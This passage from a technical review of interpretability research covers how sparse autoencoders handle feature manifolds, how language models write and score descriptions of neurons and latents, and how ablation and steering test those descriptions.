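An SAE would need four latents to describe every point on the circle exactly, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes, because a latent's strength can't be negative. Two of the four would be active at most points. If only one latent can be active at a time, the only way to lower the error is to use more latents, each covering a smaller arc.

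*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports this tiling in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. A manifold is a smooth shape, such as a circle or a helix, that may curve through several dimensions. The loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents on one circle. If more and more latents go to common manifolds, fewer remain for rare features. In one simulation, so many went to a single manifold that a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features.

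That outcome depends on how slowly the loss falls as latents are added, which is unknown for real manifolds. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the circle's centre vary between 0.5 and 2, extra latents soon stopped helping, probably because a ReLU latent has a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.9, a latent covers 26 degrees on either side of its direction at radius 1 and 63 degrees at radius 2, but never fires at radius 0.5.

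The weekday circle does vary in this way. Engels and colleagues think its full shape is closer to a cone, with a radius that depends on intensity. The varying radius makes runaway tiling less likely for ReLU SAEs, but perhaps not for TopK SAEs, which can select the nearest latent at any radius.

### How SAEs handle manifolds in practice

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe three ways an SAE can represent a manifold:

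- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents spans the manifold's dimensions and fires together across it.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own region, and latents rarely fire together.
- **Dilution:** many latents cover overlapping regions, and no small group accounts for the whole.

On artificial data with 48 known manifolds, SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. All were reasonably accurate, explaining more than 85 percent of the variance, but on average they diluted the manifolds, meaning that rebuilding a manifold took many more latents than it had dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that followed the decade.

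Similar directions turned out to be a poor guide to which latents belong together, because latents that capture a manifold may be perpendicular and latents that tile it may cover distant regions. Bhalla and colleagues got clearer groups from an Ising model, a model from physics that estimates whether two latents tend to fire together or separately after accounting for all the others. It recovered known manifolds for temperature and colour and found a new one for measurement error in scientific text. However, they compared grouping methods on only nine latents from three manifolds, and they consider such grouping an unreliable workaround.

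Some structure may be missing from the latents altogether. Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs of different sizes and sparsities tend to reconstruct the same tokens badly. He suspects the SAEs miss regions of activation space that hold dense features.

### Giving each entry several dimensions

A block-sparse dictionary replaces single latents with blocks of b directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, write the activation vector as

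x = Σ z_g D_g + r

where the sum runs over the active blocks. D_g holds the b directions of block g, z_g is a list of b strengths, which can be negative, and r is the reconstruction error. The usual rule keeps the k blocks with the largest length ‖z_g‖. A weekday block with two directions could give Monday the strengths (1, 0) and Tuesday (0.62, 0.78). Both lists have length 1, so the length indicates how strongly a weekday is present, and the position indicates which one.

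The method has three versions. The vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately. The Grassmannian version keeps the directions in a block perpendicular and uses them for both encoding and decoding. The group lasso version replaces the fixed k with a penalty that shrinks whole blocks towards zero. On artificial manifolds, the best-matching block recovered 93 to 97 percent of a manifold's variance, compared with about 53 percent for the best-matching latent of a TopK SAE.

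Blocks also give shorter descriptions. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 three-dimensional blocks are active takes 78 bits, while specifying which 30 of 3,000 latents are active takes 239 bits. Larger blocks offset part of this saving because their descriptions must include more strengths. For the vision model DINOv3, the total description was shortest with two to four dimensions per block. Even blocks with 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

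In InceptionV1, a single block covered the curve detectors' whole range of orientations, while each neuron and each of Gorton's SAE latents had covered only part of it. About 59 percent of the block's variation repeated once per full turn of the curve, 18 percent twice and 12 percent three times. The part that repeats twice may explain why some curve-detecting neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down.

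Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the Grassmannian version independently on 64 straight and 64 curved artificial features. The table gives the average share of a feature's variance recovered, both when features occurred independently and when they were correlated:

| Method | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
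| SAE, latents grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse dictionary | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The blocks performed better but still split some manifolds, usually into two nearly perpendicular parts. Changing the number of blocks didn't help, and allowing more active blocks made the splitting worse. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced it with a rule called Tournament Top-K, which skips a block if it overlaps too much with a stronger one already chosen. With this rule, the share of manifolds recovered well rose from 77 to 90 percent. On DINOv3 and CLIP, where they used ordinary blocks, most features were still spread over several blocks.

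Block size is another problem. A three-dimensional block can absorb three unrelated one-dimensional features, which brings back the mixed meanings that dictionaries are supposed to remove. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried four ways of mixing block sizes, and each time features ended up in blocks of the wrong size. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead penalizes each block for using more dimensions than it needs. It also proves that one block can hold a whole multi-dimensional feature in the best solution, but training may not reach that solution.

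### Multiplying latents

Blocks don't help when two concepts combine into something new. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, use the example of Starbucks, which is more than "star" plus "coffee". An ordinary SAE needs a separate latent for it. PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds products of strengths to the decoder:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ fᵢfⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ fᵢfⱼfₖcᵢⱼₖ

Latents i and j add the vector bᵢⱼ when both fire, and latents i, j and k add cᵢⱼₖ when all three fire. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, so PolySAE builds all these vectors from a small set of shared components, typically 64. For GPT-2 small, this increases the number of weights by about 3 percent.

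Koromilas and colleagues compared ordinary and polynomial versions of three SAE types on four language models. The two versions had similar reconstruction error, but the average F1 score for detecting a labelled class from one latent was 75 percent for the polynomial versions and 66 percent for the ordinary ones. The gain was about 12 points on GPT-2 small but only 3 on Gemma 2 2B, the largest model, so it may not hold for larger models.

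The strength of an interaction was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how often its two latents fired together, so the products don't simply reflect which latents often fire together. A language model rated 12 percent of 70,000 interactions as highly interpretable. Steering with the "Canada" and "oil" directions made GPT-2 write about the Keystone pipeline, but that experiment added the two ordinary directions without the product term, so it is stronger evidence for the latents than for the interactions.

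PolySAE doesn't solve the problem of the red square and blue circle, because its decoder uses only the feature strengths, which are the same for both pictures.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues offer the most developed case that single directions are the right unit after all. Their theory assumes that some dictionary rebuilds every activation vector exactly from at most K entries, with no negative strengths. The directions must also be distinct enough that, for some fixed γ above zero and any list v with at most 2K non-zero entries,

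‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

where the columns of A are the directions. Two different lists of K strengths then never give the same vector, because their difference has at most 2K non-zero entries and can't cancel out. The atomic features are the entries of this dictionary. If the inputs combine them in enough ways, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity fits exactly.

Nobody can observe the atomic features directly, so Peng and colleagues tested three predictions about SAEs. Many latents in a small SAE should also appear in every larger one, SAEs trained on different text should share latents, and large enough SAEs should contain both broad and narrow concepts. The roughly 70 percent persistence and 26 to 59 percent overlap reported earlier support the first two. They tested the third with labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. At every level of the hierarchies, average recovery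 was highest in SAEs of the two largest sizes, 65,536 and 131,072 latents.

Some researchers attribute many mixed or overlapping latents to dictionaries that are too small or too sparse. One latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, but in the largest dictionary these had separate latents. The median cosine similarity between latents for prefixes beginning with "a" also fell, from 0.14 at 32,768 latents to 0.01 at 131,072, though the larger dictionary allowed twice as many active latents.

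Peng and colleagues argue that manifolds fit this picture. They recorded the strengths of 12 month-related latents on all 366 dates and plotted them without using the latents' directions. The plot recovered the manifold seen in the original embeddings. A plot of eight colour latents did the same for 374 colours, and those latents also fired on matching paintings. But they selected the latents by inspection, and a set of latents that tiles a manifold would produce the same plots.

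The weekday circle is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' own definition of atomic directions. Any three directions in a plane can be weighted to sum to zero, so if K is at least 2, the distinctness condition allows at most two atomic directions there. Seven weekday latents in one plane therefore can't all be atomic. They could be if they extended into enough other dimensions, but Engels and colleagues' intervention still worked after they removed almost everything outside the plane. That result comes from Mistral and Llama, while Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, so the two findings don't directly conflict.

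Finding the same latents in every dictionary doesn't show that they are atomic either. Seven weekday latents could recur simply because seven days appear in text. A continuous concept such as hue would be a more informative test, because latents that merely tile it could sit at different positions in each dictionary, while atomic latents should keep the same positions.

### When one direction is enough

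A single direction gives one number per input, which is easy to threshold, plot and describe, even if some concepts need more than one direction. The axes inside a block are arbitrary, since rotating them doesn't change the reconstruction. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues therefore have to find each block's main axes of variation before they can interpret it.

Interventions are also simpler with single directions. Removing "pencil" means setting one strength to zero, while changing a position on a manifold requires choosing a new point. Raising a "Monday" latent alone may push the activation vector off the circle into a region where the model's activations rarely fall, but with seven weekday latents, a researcher can switch Monday off and Tuesday on.

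A Monday latent is more convenient than a weekday block for finding text about Mondays, but the block is more useful for explaining how the model counts forward two days. Latents whose descriptions form a series, such as weekdays, decades or angles, are worth examining together. Rebuilding the activations from the whole series and plotting them can show whether the latents belong to one variable.

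## Writing and scoring the descriptions

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a human expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. At that rate, describing a dictionary of 131,072 latents would take nearly four years of full-time work. Language models therefore write most descriptions of both neurons and latents, and usually score them too.

### From passages to a description

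Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for this. With one addition (step 3), it runs as follows:

1. **Run a large, varied body of text through the model** and record where each unit fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens.
2. **Choose passages that activate the unit,** at all strengths. They used 40 passages of 32 tokens each.
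3. **Add near misses,** which are passages that resemble the active ones but don't activate the unit.
4. **Ask a language model for a short description.** Mark the active tokens in each passage and give their strengths.
5. **Score the description** on passages that the describing model has not seen.

As with images, showing only the strongest examples tends to produce a narrow description. For one latent, the strongest examples led to a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, but the latent also fired on "buff" and "Buffy". A description written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths included these words. A judge using it could tell active passages from inactive ones with 93 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent using the narrower description.

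Sampling the whole range can also make a description worse. Another latent's strongest passages were clearly about food, often leftovers. Including weaker activations obscured the pattern, and the description only vaguely mentioned prepositions and articles. It was 54 percent accurate, compared with 89 percent for the description based on the strongest passages. It is therefore worth writing a description from each sample and keeping the one that scores better across all strengths.

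Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce go further and generate many candidate descriptions for each neuron. For one neuron, five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The best described the neuron as firing on word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while others mentioned technical information or official documents. Most of the benefit came from the first few extra candidates. Asking the describing model to reason step by step did not help in either project.

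Near misses are important because most latents fire on less than 0.1 percent of text, so a random inactive passage is nearly always about something else. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but random passages would rarely reveal this because few contain "stop". Better test passages would include "stop" in other contexts or activate a latent with a similar direction.

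### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. They then had GPT-4 use each description to predict the neuron's activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the description didn't help.

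The average score was only 0.151. OpenAI's summary of the project reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 percent, scored at least 0.8, and that most of these were not very interesting. Huang and colleagues later counted 1,700. Bau Lab's teaching notes, *Automated Interpretability*, add that scores fell in deeper layers.

A low score may mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, that the description is poor, or that the simulating model failed to apply a good description. High scores are also ambiguous because they may partly reflect the simulating model's own skill at recognising patterns, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*.

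Simulation is also poor at catching descriptions that are too broad. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron that fires on "2000" but is described as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". Each simulation score used ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The error can only show up if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in 10,000 contains it, the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.05 percent.

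### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues treat a description as a classifier that should separate passages that activate the latent from those that don't. In detection, a language model reads the description and decides which whole passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether those are the tokens that activate it. They used 100 active passages per latent, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 inactive ones. The median accuracy was about 75 percent on both tests, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

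Fuzzing and detection catch different errors. One latent had the description "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The judge could recognise a correctly marked "is", so fuzzing accuracy was 90 percent. But the description did not indicate which of the many sentences containing "is" would activate the latent, and detection accuracy was 43 percent. Another latent, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 97 percent on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because recognising a marked link is much easier than predicting which part of the link will activate the latent.

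Two cheaper scores don't require a judge to answer questions. Embedding scoring uses a small model to measure how similar each passage is to the description. Surprisal scoring measures how much the description helps a language model predict the passage. The table gives the cost for 100,000 latents, and the rank correlation with human ratings of 81 descriptions:

| Score | Main weakness | Cost | Agreement with people |
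|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Misses false alarms on uncommon text | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Accepts the right topic with the wrong token | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Accepts the right token without its context | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Underrates descriptions of grammar | About $50 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | Agrees poorly with simulation | Not reported | 0.34 |

All costs except embedding are for Llama 3.1 70B. Simulation is cheaper if the software can read the model's probabilities for every token at once, which many commercial services don't allow.

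### Intruders, sorting and new text

An intruder test checks the unit without using a description, so poor wording can't lower the score. A judge sees several passages that activate the unit and one that doesn't, and tries to pick the odd one out. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that people's accuracy closely tracked that of language models, and that strong activations were easier to judge than weak ones. Across 56 latents, human accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores.

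A good result shows that the passages activating the unit share a property, but not that the unit fires whenever that property is present. Ten such passages could all be about football even if the unit stays inactive on most football articles.

In a sort test, a judge receives a mixture of passages from two or more units and tries to match each passage to its unit, with or without descriptions of the units. The test's difficulty depends on which units are chosen. Separating French recipes from computer code is easy, but separating them from French restaurant reviews requires a precise description.

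The tests described so far mostly start from passages that activate the unit. EleutherAI also tried starting from the description. They had a language model write ten passages that fit it, then counted how many activated the latent. For a significant fraction of 300 latents in GPT-2, the new passages did not activate the latent, either because the description left out necessary context or because the writing model produced poor examples.

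This test works well for descriptions that are too broad, but not for ones that are too narrow. If the description of the "stop" latent mentioned only "don't", every new passage written from that description might activate the latent, and the test would not show that "won't stop" also activates it.

### Describing effects, and more than one concept

Some units are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by what activates them. EleutherAI found a latent that fired on function words and punctuation marks with no obvious pattern. Multiplying its direction by the model's output weights showed that it made tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself" more likely. "Promotes female pronouns" is therefore a much better description than a list of the words that activate it.

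Paulo and colleagues score such descriptions by generating text with and without an intervention on the latent. A language model then estimates how likely the description is, given each text:

S = average of [log p(description | changed text) − log p(description | ordinary text)]

The score is positive if the intervention makes the description easier to guess. A strong enough intervention can make almost any effect obvious, so latents are compared at the same strength, measured by how far the model's output probabilities shift. In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Some latents that seem uninterpretable may therefore have the wrong kind of description.

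Other units need more than one description. Choi and colleagues describe the positive and negative ends of each neuron separately, because neurons in Llama 3.1 can take values of either sign. One neuron's most negative values came from passages about the Pacific Northwest, and its most positive values came from passages mentioning the "eastern sierra" or the "east coast". Describing the negative end as "West Coast" and the positive end as "East Coast" is clearer than using a single description for both.

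If one end still mixes meanings, a researcher can group its passages and describe each group. As with the logical formulas for vision units, adding concepts nearly always improves the fit to passages already seen, so the researcher should keep an added concept only if it improves the score on new passages.

### Every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

Choi and colleagues described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the best descriptions from an earlier round, had it write 25 candidates each for the positive and negative activations of every neuron, and kept the candidate with the highest simulation score in each set. To make so many simulations affordable, they also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations. The project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

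On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored an average of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the human expert's. The expert, one of the authors, could see the simulation scores and revise, but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions like the automatic ones. With a simulator that had no such training, the gap was slightly smaller, at 0.38 to 0.34. The automatic descriptions are therefore at least competitive with one expert's on this measure, although the scores depend far more on the simulator than on whether a person or a machine wrote the descriptions.

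Like the original simulation score, these scores mostly reflect the neurons' strongest activations, because each test used the 20 passages that activated the neuron most strongly and only five random ones. Users of Transluce's interface found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

### Agents that run experiments

An agent can choose its own experiments and write near misses as needed, instead of working from a fixed set of passages. For the "stop" latent, it might write "please stop", "don't stop" and "never stop", check which ones activate the latent, and use the results to choose the next test.

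OpenAI reported a simple version in 2023. GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its own description, then revised the description using the neuron's activations on them, which raised the scores. MAIA used a more flexible approach on vision units, and Goodfire has since used agents to describe a language model's neurons. Agents cost more per unit, so EleutherAI suggests describing every unit with cheaper methods and using agents only where those methods disagree.

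An agent that keeps revising its description can patch it to fit each counterexample it finds. The final score should therefore come from passages the agent did not use in its experiments.

### The base-rate problem

A description can do well on a balanced test and still be a poor guide to ordinary text. Suppose a unit is active on one passage in 1,000, and a judge using its description is right about 95 percent of active passages and 95 percent of inactive ones. In 100,000 passages, the results would be:

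| | Unit active | Unit inactive |
|---|---|---|
| All passages | 100 | 99,900 |
| Passages the judge flags | 95 | 4,995 |

The judge flags 5,090 passages, but the unit is active on only 95 of them, or 1.9 percent. This share is the judge's precision. In general,

precision = ph / (ph + (1 − p)a)

where p is the share of passages on which the unit is active, h is the share of active passages the judge flags, and a is the share of inactive passages it flags by mistake.

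It is not unusual for a latent to fire on only one passage in 1,000. Paulo and colleagues' descriptions typically reached 75 percent accuracy. At that accuracy, if the judge made errors equally often on active and inactive passages, only about 0.3 percent of the passages it marked as active for such a latent would be active.

In the first example, precision would reach 50 percent only if the false-alarm rate fell from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent. A test with 100 inactive passages can't measure a rate that low. Even if the judge got all 100 right, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent, which would give a precision of about 3 percent. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 inactive passages with no errors.

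A less demanding test is to search a large body of text for passages that fit the description and count how many activate the unit. The share that do is the description's precision. Some of the mismatches will be mistakes by the judge that decides which passages fit, so it helps to read a sample of them. Low precision is a serious problem if a description such as "medical advice" leads someone to assume that the unit responds to medical advice in general, though it may not matter to someone browsing for interesting units.

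### An audit of the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence. The described neuron fired on 64 percent of these sentences. To measure recall, they collected sentences on which the neuron did fire. The description fitted the active words in 50 percent of them.

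A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday evening but not on one about Thursday. It also fired on a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

The audit counted any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 had written the descriptions from strong activations. This difference could explain some of the low recall, but not the low precision, because a higher threshold would only reduce the number of sentences on which the neuron counted as firing.

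Among these neurons, the simulation score was almost unrelated to the F1 score (a correlation of −0.1). All the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes any relationship hard to detect. Still, a score above 0.8 evidently doesn't guarantee a reliable description.

### Narrow datasets and unstable scores

In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in one dataset often had an obvious theme, but the top sentences from another dataset had a different one. For example, a neuron that responds to final outcomes might seem to respond to court verdicts in legal documents and to football scores in sports news. Testing the description on new passages from the same dataset would not reveal the problem.

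The choice of text also determines which units can be described. In one dictionary of 131,072 latents, 15 percent never fired on Paulo and colleagues' sample of web text, compared with only 1 percent on a sample of the Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices affect the scores. They scored about 250 latents from each of two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. The table shows what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 would mean that every latent kept its score, and values near or below 0 mean that the scores were mostly noise. The first figure in each pair is for Pythia:

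| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages drawn from the same text | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Drawing different passages changed the rankings so much that, on detection and simulation, the ten best latents from two draws overlapped about as much as two random selections would. Averages varied much less. On Pythia, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, including computer code. But the design of the SAE accounted for at most 11 percent of the variation in scores, so small differences between published averages may come from the scoring procedure.

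The instability may be partly due to the small amount of text. Van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 passages from each collection, so a latent that fires on one passage in 1,000 would have only about ten active examples. Paulo and colleagues used about 30 times as many tokens, and their fuzzing scores agreed well with human ratings, which would be unlikely if the scores had been as unstable as those in the table. The comparison would be worth repeating with more text before abandoning fuzzing.

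### Good scores for a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good scores show that an SAE has found something the model learned. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the randomised models, and scored descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The scores differed more in small models.

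In a control experiment, the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, even if the token was repeated. The scores fell nearly to chance. This suggests that random networks score well because they preserve the identity of each token, which an SAE can then recover with latents that are very easy to describe, such as one that fires only on the word "file".

Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how widely each latent's activations were spread over different tokens. In the randomised models, latents tended to fire on one or a few tokens. In the trained models, activations were spread more widely in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features.

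The result led to an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, in which several commenters blamed the scoring methods rather than SAEs. One had checked three random-model latents in the paper's appendix and found that all three were single-token latents. Another expected latents from random networks to be much worse than those from real ones. A commenter also quoted Bricken and colleagues, who could make little sense of the latents from their own randomised model, apart from the single-token ones.

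Heap and colleagues largely agree with these replies. They say their result shows only that a high average score is not enough to establish that SAEs find learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them. The two sides disagree mainly about how surprising this result should be.

One remedy is to score single-token latents separately. EleutherAI finds them by placing a token that activates a latent among 19 random tokens. If the latent still fires in most of these passages, it doesn't depend on context. Comparing only the remaining latents would be a fairer test of what training adds.

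### The baselines a score needs

The simplest baseline is to score a unit using another unit's description. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, these mismatched descriptions gave a median accuracy of 51 percent, so the judge wasn't getting the answers from the passages alone.

The mix of active and inactive passages in the test also affects how to interpret a score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes how SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, scores each description on four active passages and ten random ones. If the score is the share of passages judged correctly, a judge who always answers "inactive" gets about 71 percent, so a result of 80 percent would be only about nine points better.

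Bills and colleagues used a harder baseline for comparison, a token lookup table that predicts each token's average activation and ignores context. If a description scores no better than the table, its score is no evidence that its claims about context are right.

A dictionary's scores need a baseline for comparison. The obvious choice is the model's own neurons, preferably with only the most active ones kept at each token, because sparse units can score well more easily. Paulo and colleagues found that this raised the neurons' scores, but they remained well below those of the latents.

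The dictionary should also score higher than one with random weights. An untrained SAE reached only 54 to 55 percent accuracy in the same study, but partly trained SAEs are much harder to beat. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze either the encoder weights or the directions at their random starting values, or let the directions move only a limited distance. These baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

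The version with limited movement came closest to the full SAE, but that comparison is less damaging than it looks. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which still allowed it to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature orthogonal to that start. When only the directions are frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, and most description scores measure only that.

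Vision dictionaries need the same checks. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), one existing measure gave an untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. Of the measures compared, only those proposed in the paper clearly separated trained SAEs from both an untrained SAE and random activations.

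## Testing whether entries do what their descriptions say

A description can predict exactly when a latent fires and still be wrong about what the latent does to the model's output. Good descriptions also can't make up for what the dictionary leaves out. A dictionary with only one latent would miss nearly everything in the activations, even if that latent were described very well. Conversely, a layer's own neurons reconstruct every activation vector perfectly, however badly people describe them.

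To test a whole dictionary, researchers replace a layer's activation vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how the model's predictions change. To test one entry, they change only that entry's activation and check whether the output changes as the description predicts.

### What the whole dictionary preserves

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures the size of the reconstruction error, but not whether the model depends on what is missing. Measures of the model's output test this.

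One of these is the KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones. If the original model gives token t the probability p(t), and the model with the reconstruction inserted gives it q(t), then

KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and it is zero only if the two sets of predictions are identical. The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the token that comes next, so it can stay the same when other probabilities change. Suppose the original model gives "tea", "coffee" and "water" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the next word is "tea", the loss is the same for both models, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

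Loss recovered puts the rise in loss on a scale from 0 (as bad as removing the layer) to 1 (no damage):

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_inserted) / (L_ablated − L_original)

Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 8.0 when the layer's activations are set to zero, and 3.2 with the reconstruction inserted. The loss recovered is (8.0 − 3.2)/(8.0 − 3.0) = 96 percent.

The score depends heavily on how much ablating the layer raises the loss. The reconstruction adds 0.2 to the loss in either case, but the same dictionary would score 98 percent if ablation raised the loss from 3.0 to 13.0 and 80 percent if ablation raised it only to 4.0.

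A rise of 0.2 in a language model's loss can mean a large drop in capability, because loss falls slowly as training compute increases. If each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 3.4 percent, getting from 3.2 to 3.0 takes about 3.6 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues' largest GPT-4 dictionary is a more extreme case, with a high loss-recovered score but a tenfold reduction in effective compute.

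The average rise in loss can also hide a large rise on a small share of tokens. An average rise of 0.2 could mean that loss rose by 4 on 5 percent of tokens and did not change on the rest. On those tokens, the probability of the correct token would fall by a factor of about 55. If they were the answers to arithmetic problems, the model would still write fluently but could no longer do arithmetic. It is therefore worth testing the altered model on the tasks the dictionary is meant to explain.

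### What the reconstruction error contains

The reconstruction error may include noise, dense or curved structure, rare features that have no latent, and the part of each feature's strength that shrinkage removes.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares squared lengths, so a small FVU can correspond to a long error vector. The SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained on the small language model Pythia-70M in *Sparse Feature Circuits* left 1 to 15 percent of the variance unexplained, so the typical error vector was about 10 to 39 percent as long as the activation vector's deviation from its average. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) explained at least 65 percent of the variance, so their typical error vector could be up to 59 percent as long as that deviation.

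One way to test whether the error matters is to replace it with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector does much less damage than the SAE's own error, the dictionary is missing things the model relies on. Wes Gurnee's 2024 post on this subject is titled "SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological".

Changing the latents can't change the error, so a researcher who tests only latents can miss a cause. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a likely example in Gemma 3 4B. They took passages that the model translated well in one direction (such as Hindi to English) and badly in another (such as Kashmiri to Chinese). They copied the activation vector at the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one. By layer 16, this switched most outputs to English.

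A vector copied from an unrelated passage switched the output language just as well, so the switch did not depend on the passage's content. Adding a single average direction also worked, but no set of SAE latents reproduced the switch. Someone with only the dictionary might have concluded that the layer did not control the output language in this way.

### Ablating one latent

To remove latent i and leave everything else in place, subtract its contribution from the activation vector:

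x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

Subtracting a latent's contribution from the original activation keeps the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation the dictionary fails to reproduce. Replacing the activation with a reconstruction that omits the latent would also remove this error, and the resulting damage could hide the latent's own effect.

The test should use text on which the latent fires naturally, at both moderate and high strengths, and researchers should state their prediction before running it. If the description is "promotes female pronouns", removing the latent should lower the probabilities of "she" and "her" and barely affect "the". Zero may be an unusual value for a dense latent, so setting the latent to its average is safer than setting it to zero.

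Measuring a latent's effect requires a control. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, selected latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B whose directions promote a coherent set of tokens. They paired each with a control latent that fired at the same position and had a direction of similar length, but did not promote a coherent set of tokens. Removing the selected latent changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing the control changed that score by at most 0.13.

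This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the directions but not the strengths at which the latents fired, and they used text that activated the selected latent most strongly. They may therefore have subtracted much more for the selected latent than for the control. A stricter control would match the length of the whole contribution, fᵢdᵢ.

If ablating a latent has no effect, its description may still be right. Another latent may carry the same information, in which case both have to be ablated together. Or later layers may read the information from a different token position. In Qian and Scherrer's experiments, latents in later layers clearly distinguished related target languages, but interventions at the last token didn't change which language the model chose.

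### Steering one latent

Steering sets a latent to a chosen strength c instead of removing it:

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

Templeton and colleagues did this at every token position and left the reconstruction error unchanged. They expressed c as a multiple of the latent's highest activation on the SAE's training data and typically tried multiples from −10 to 10. At around 100 times the maximum, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

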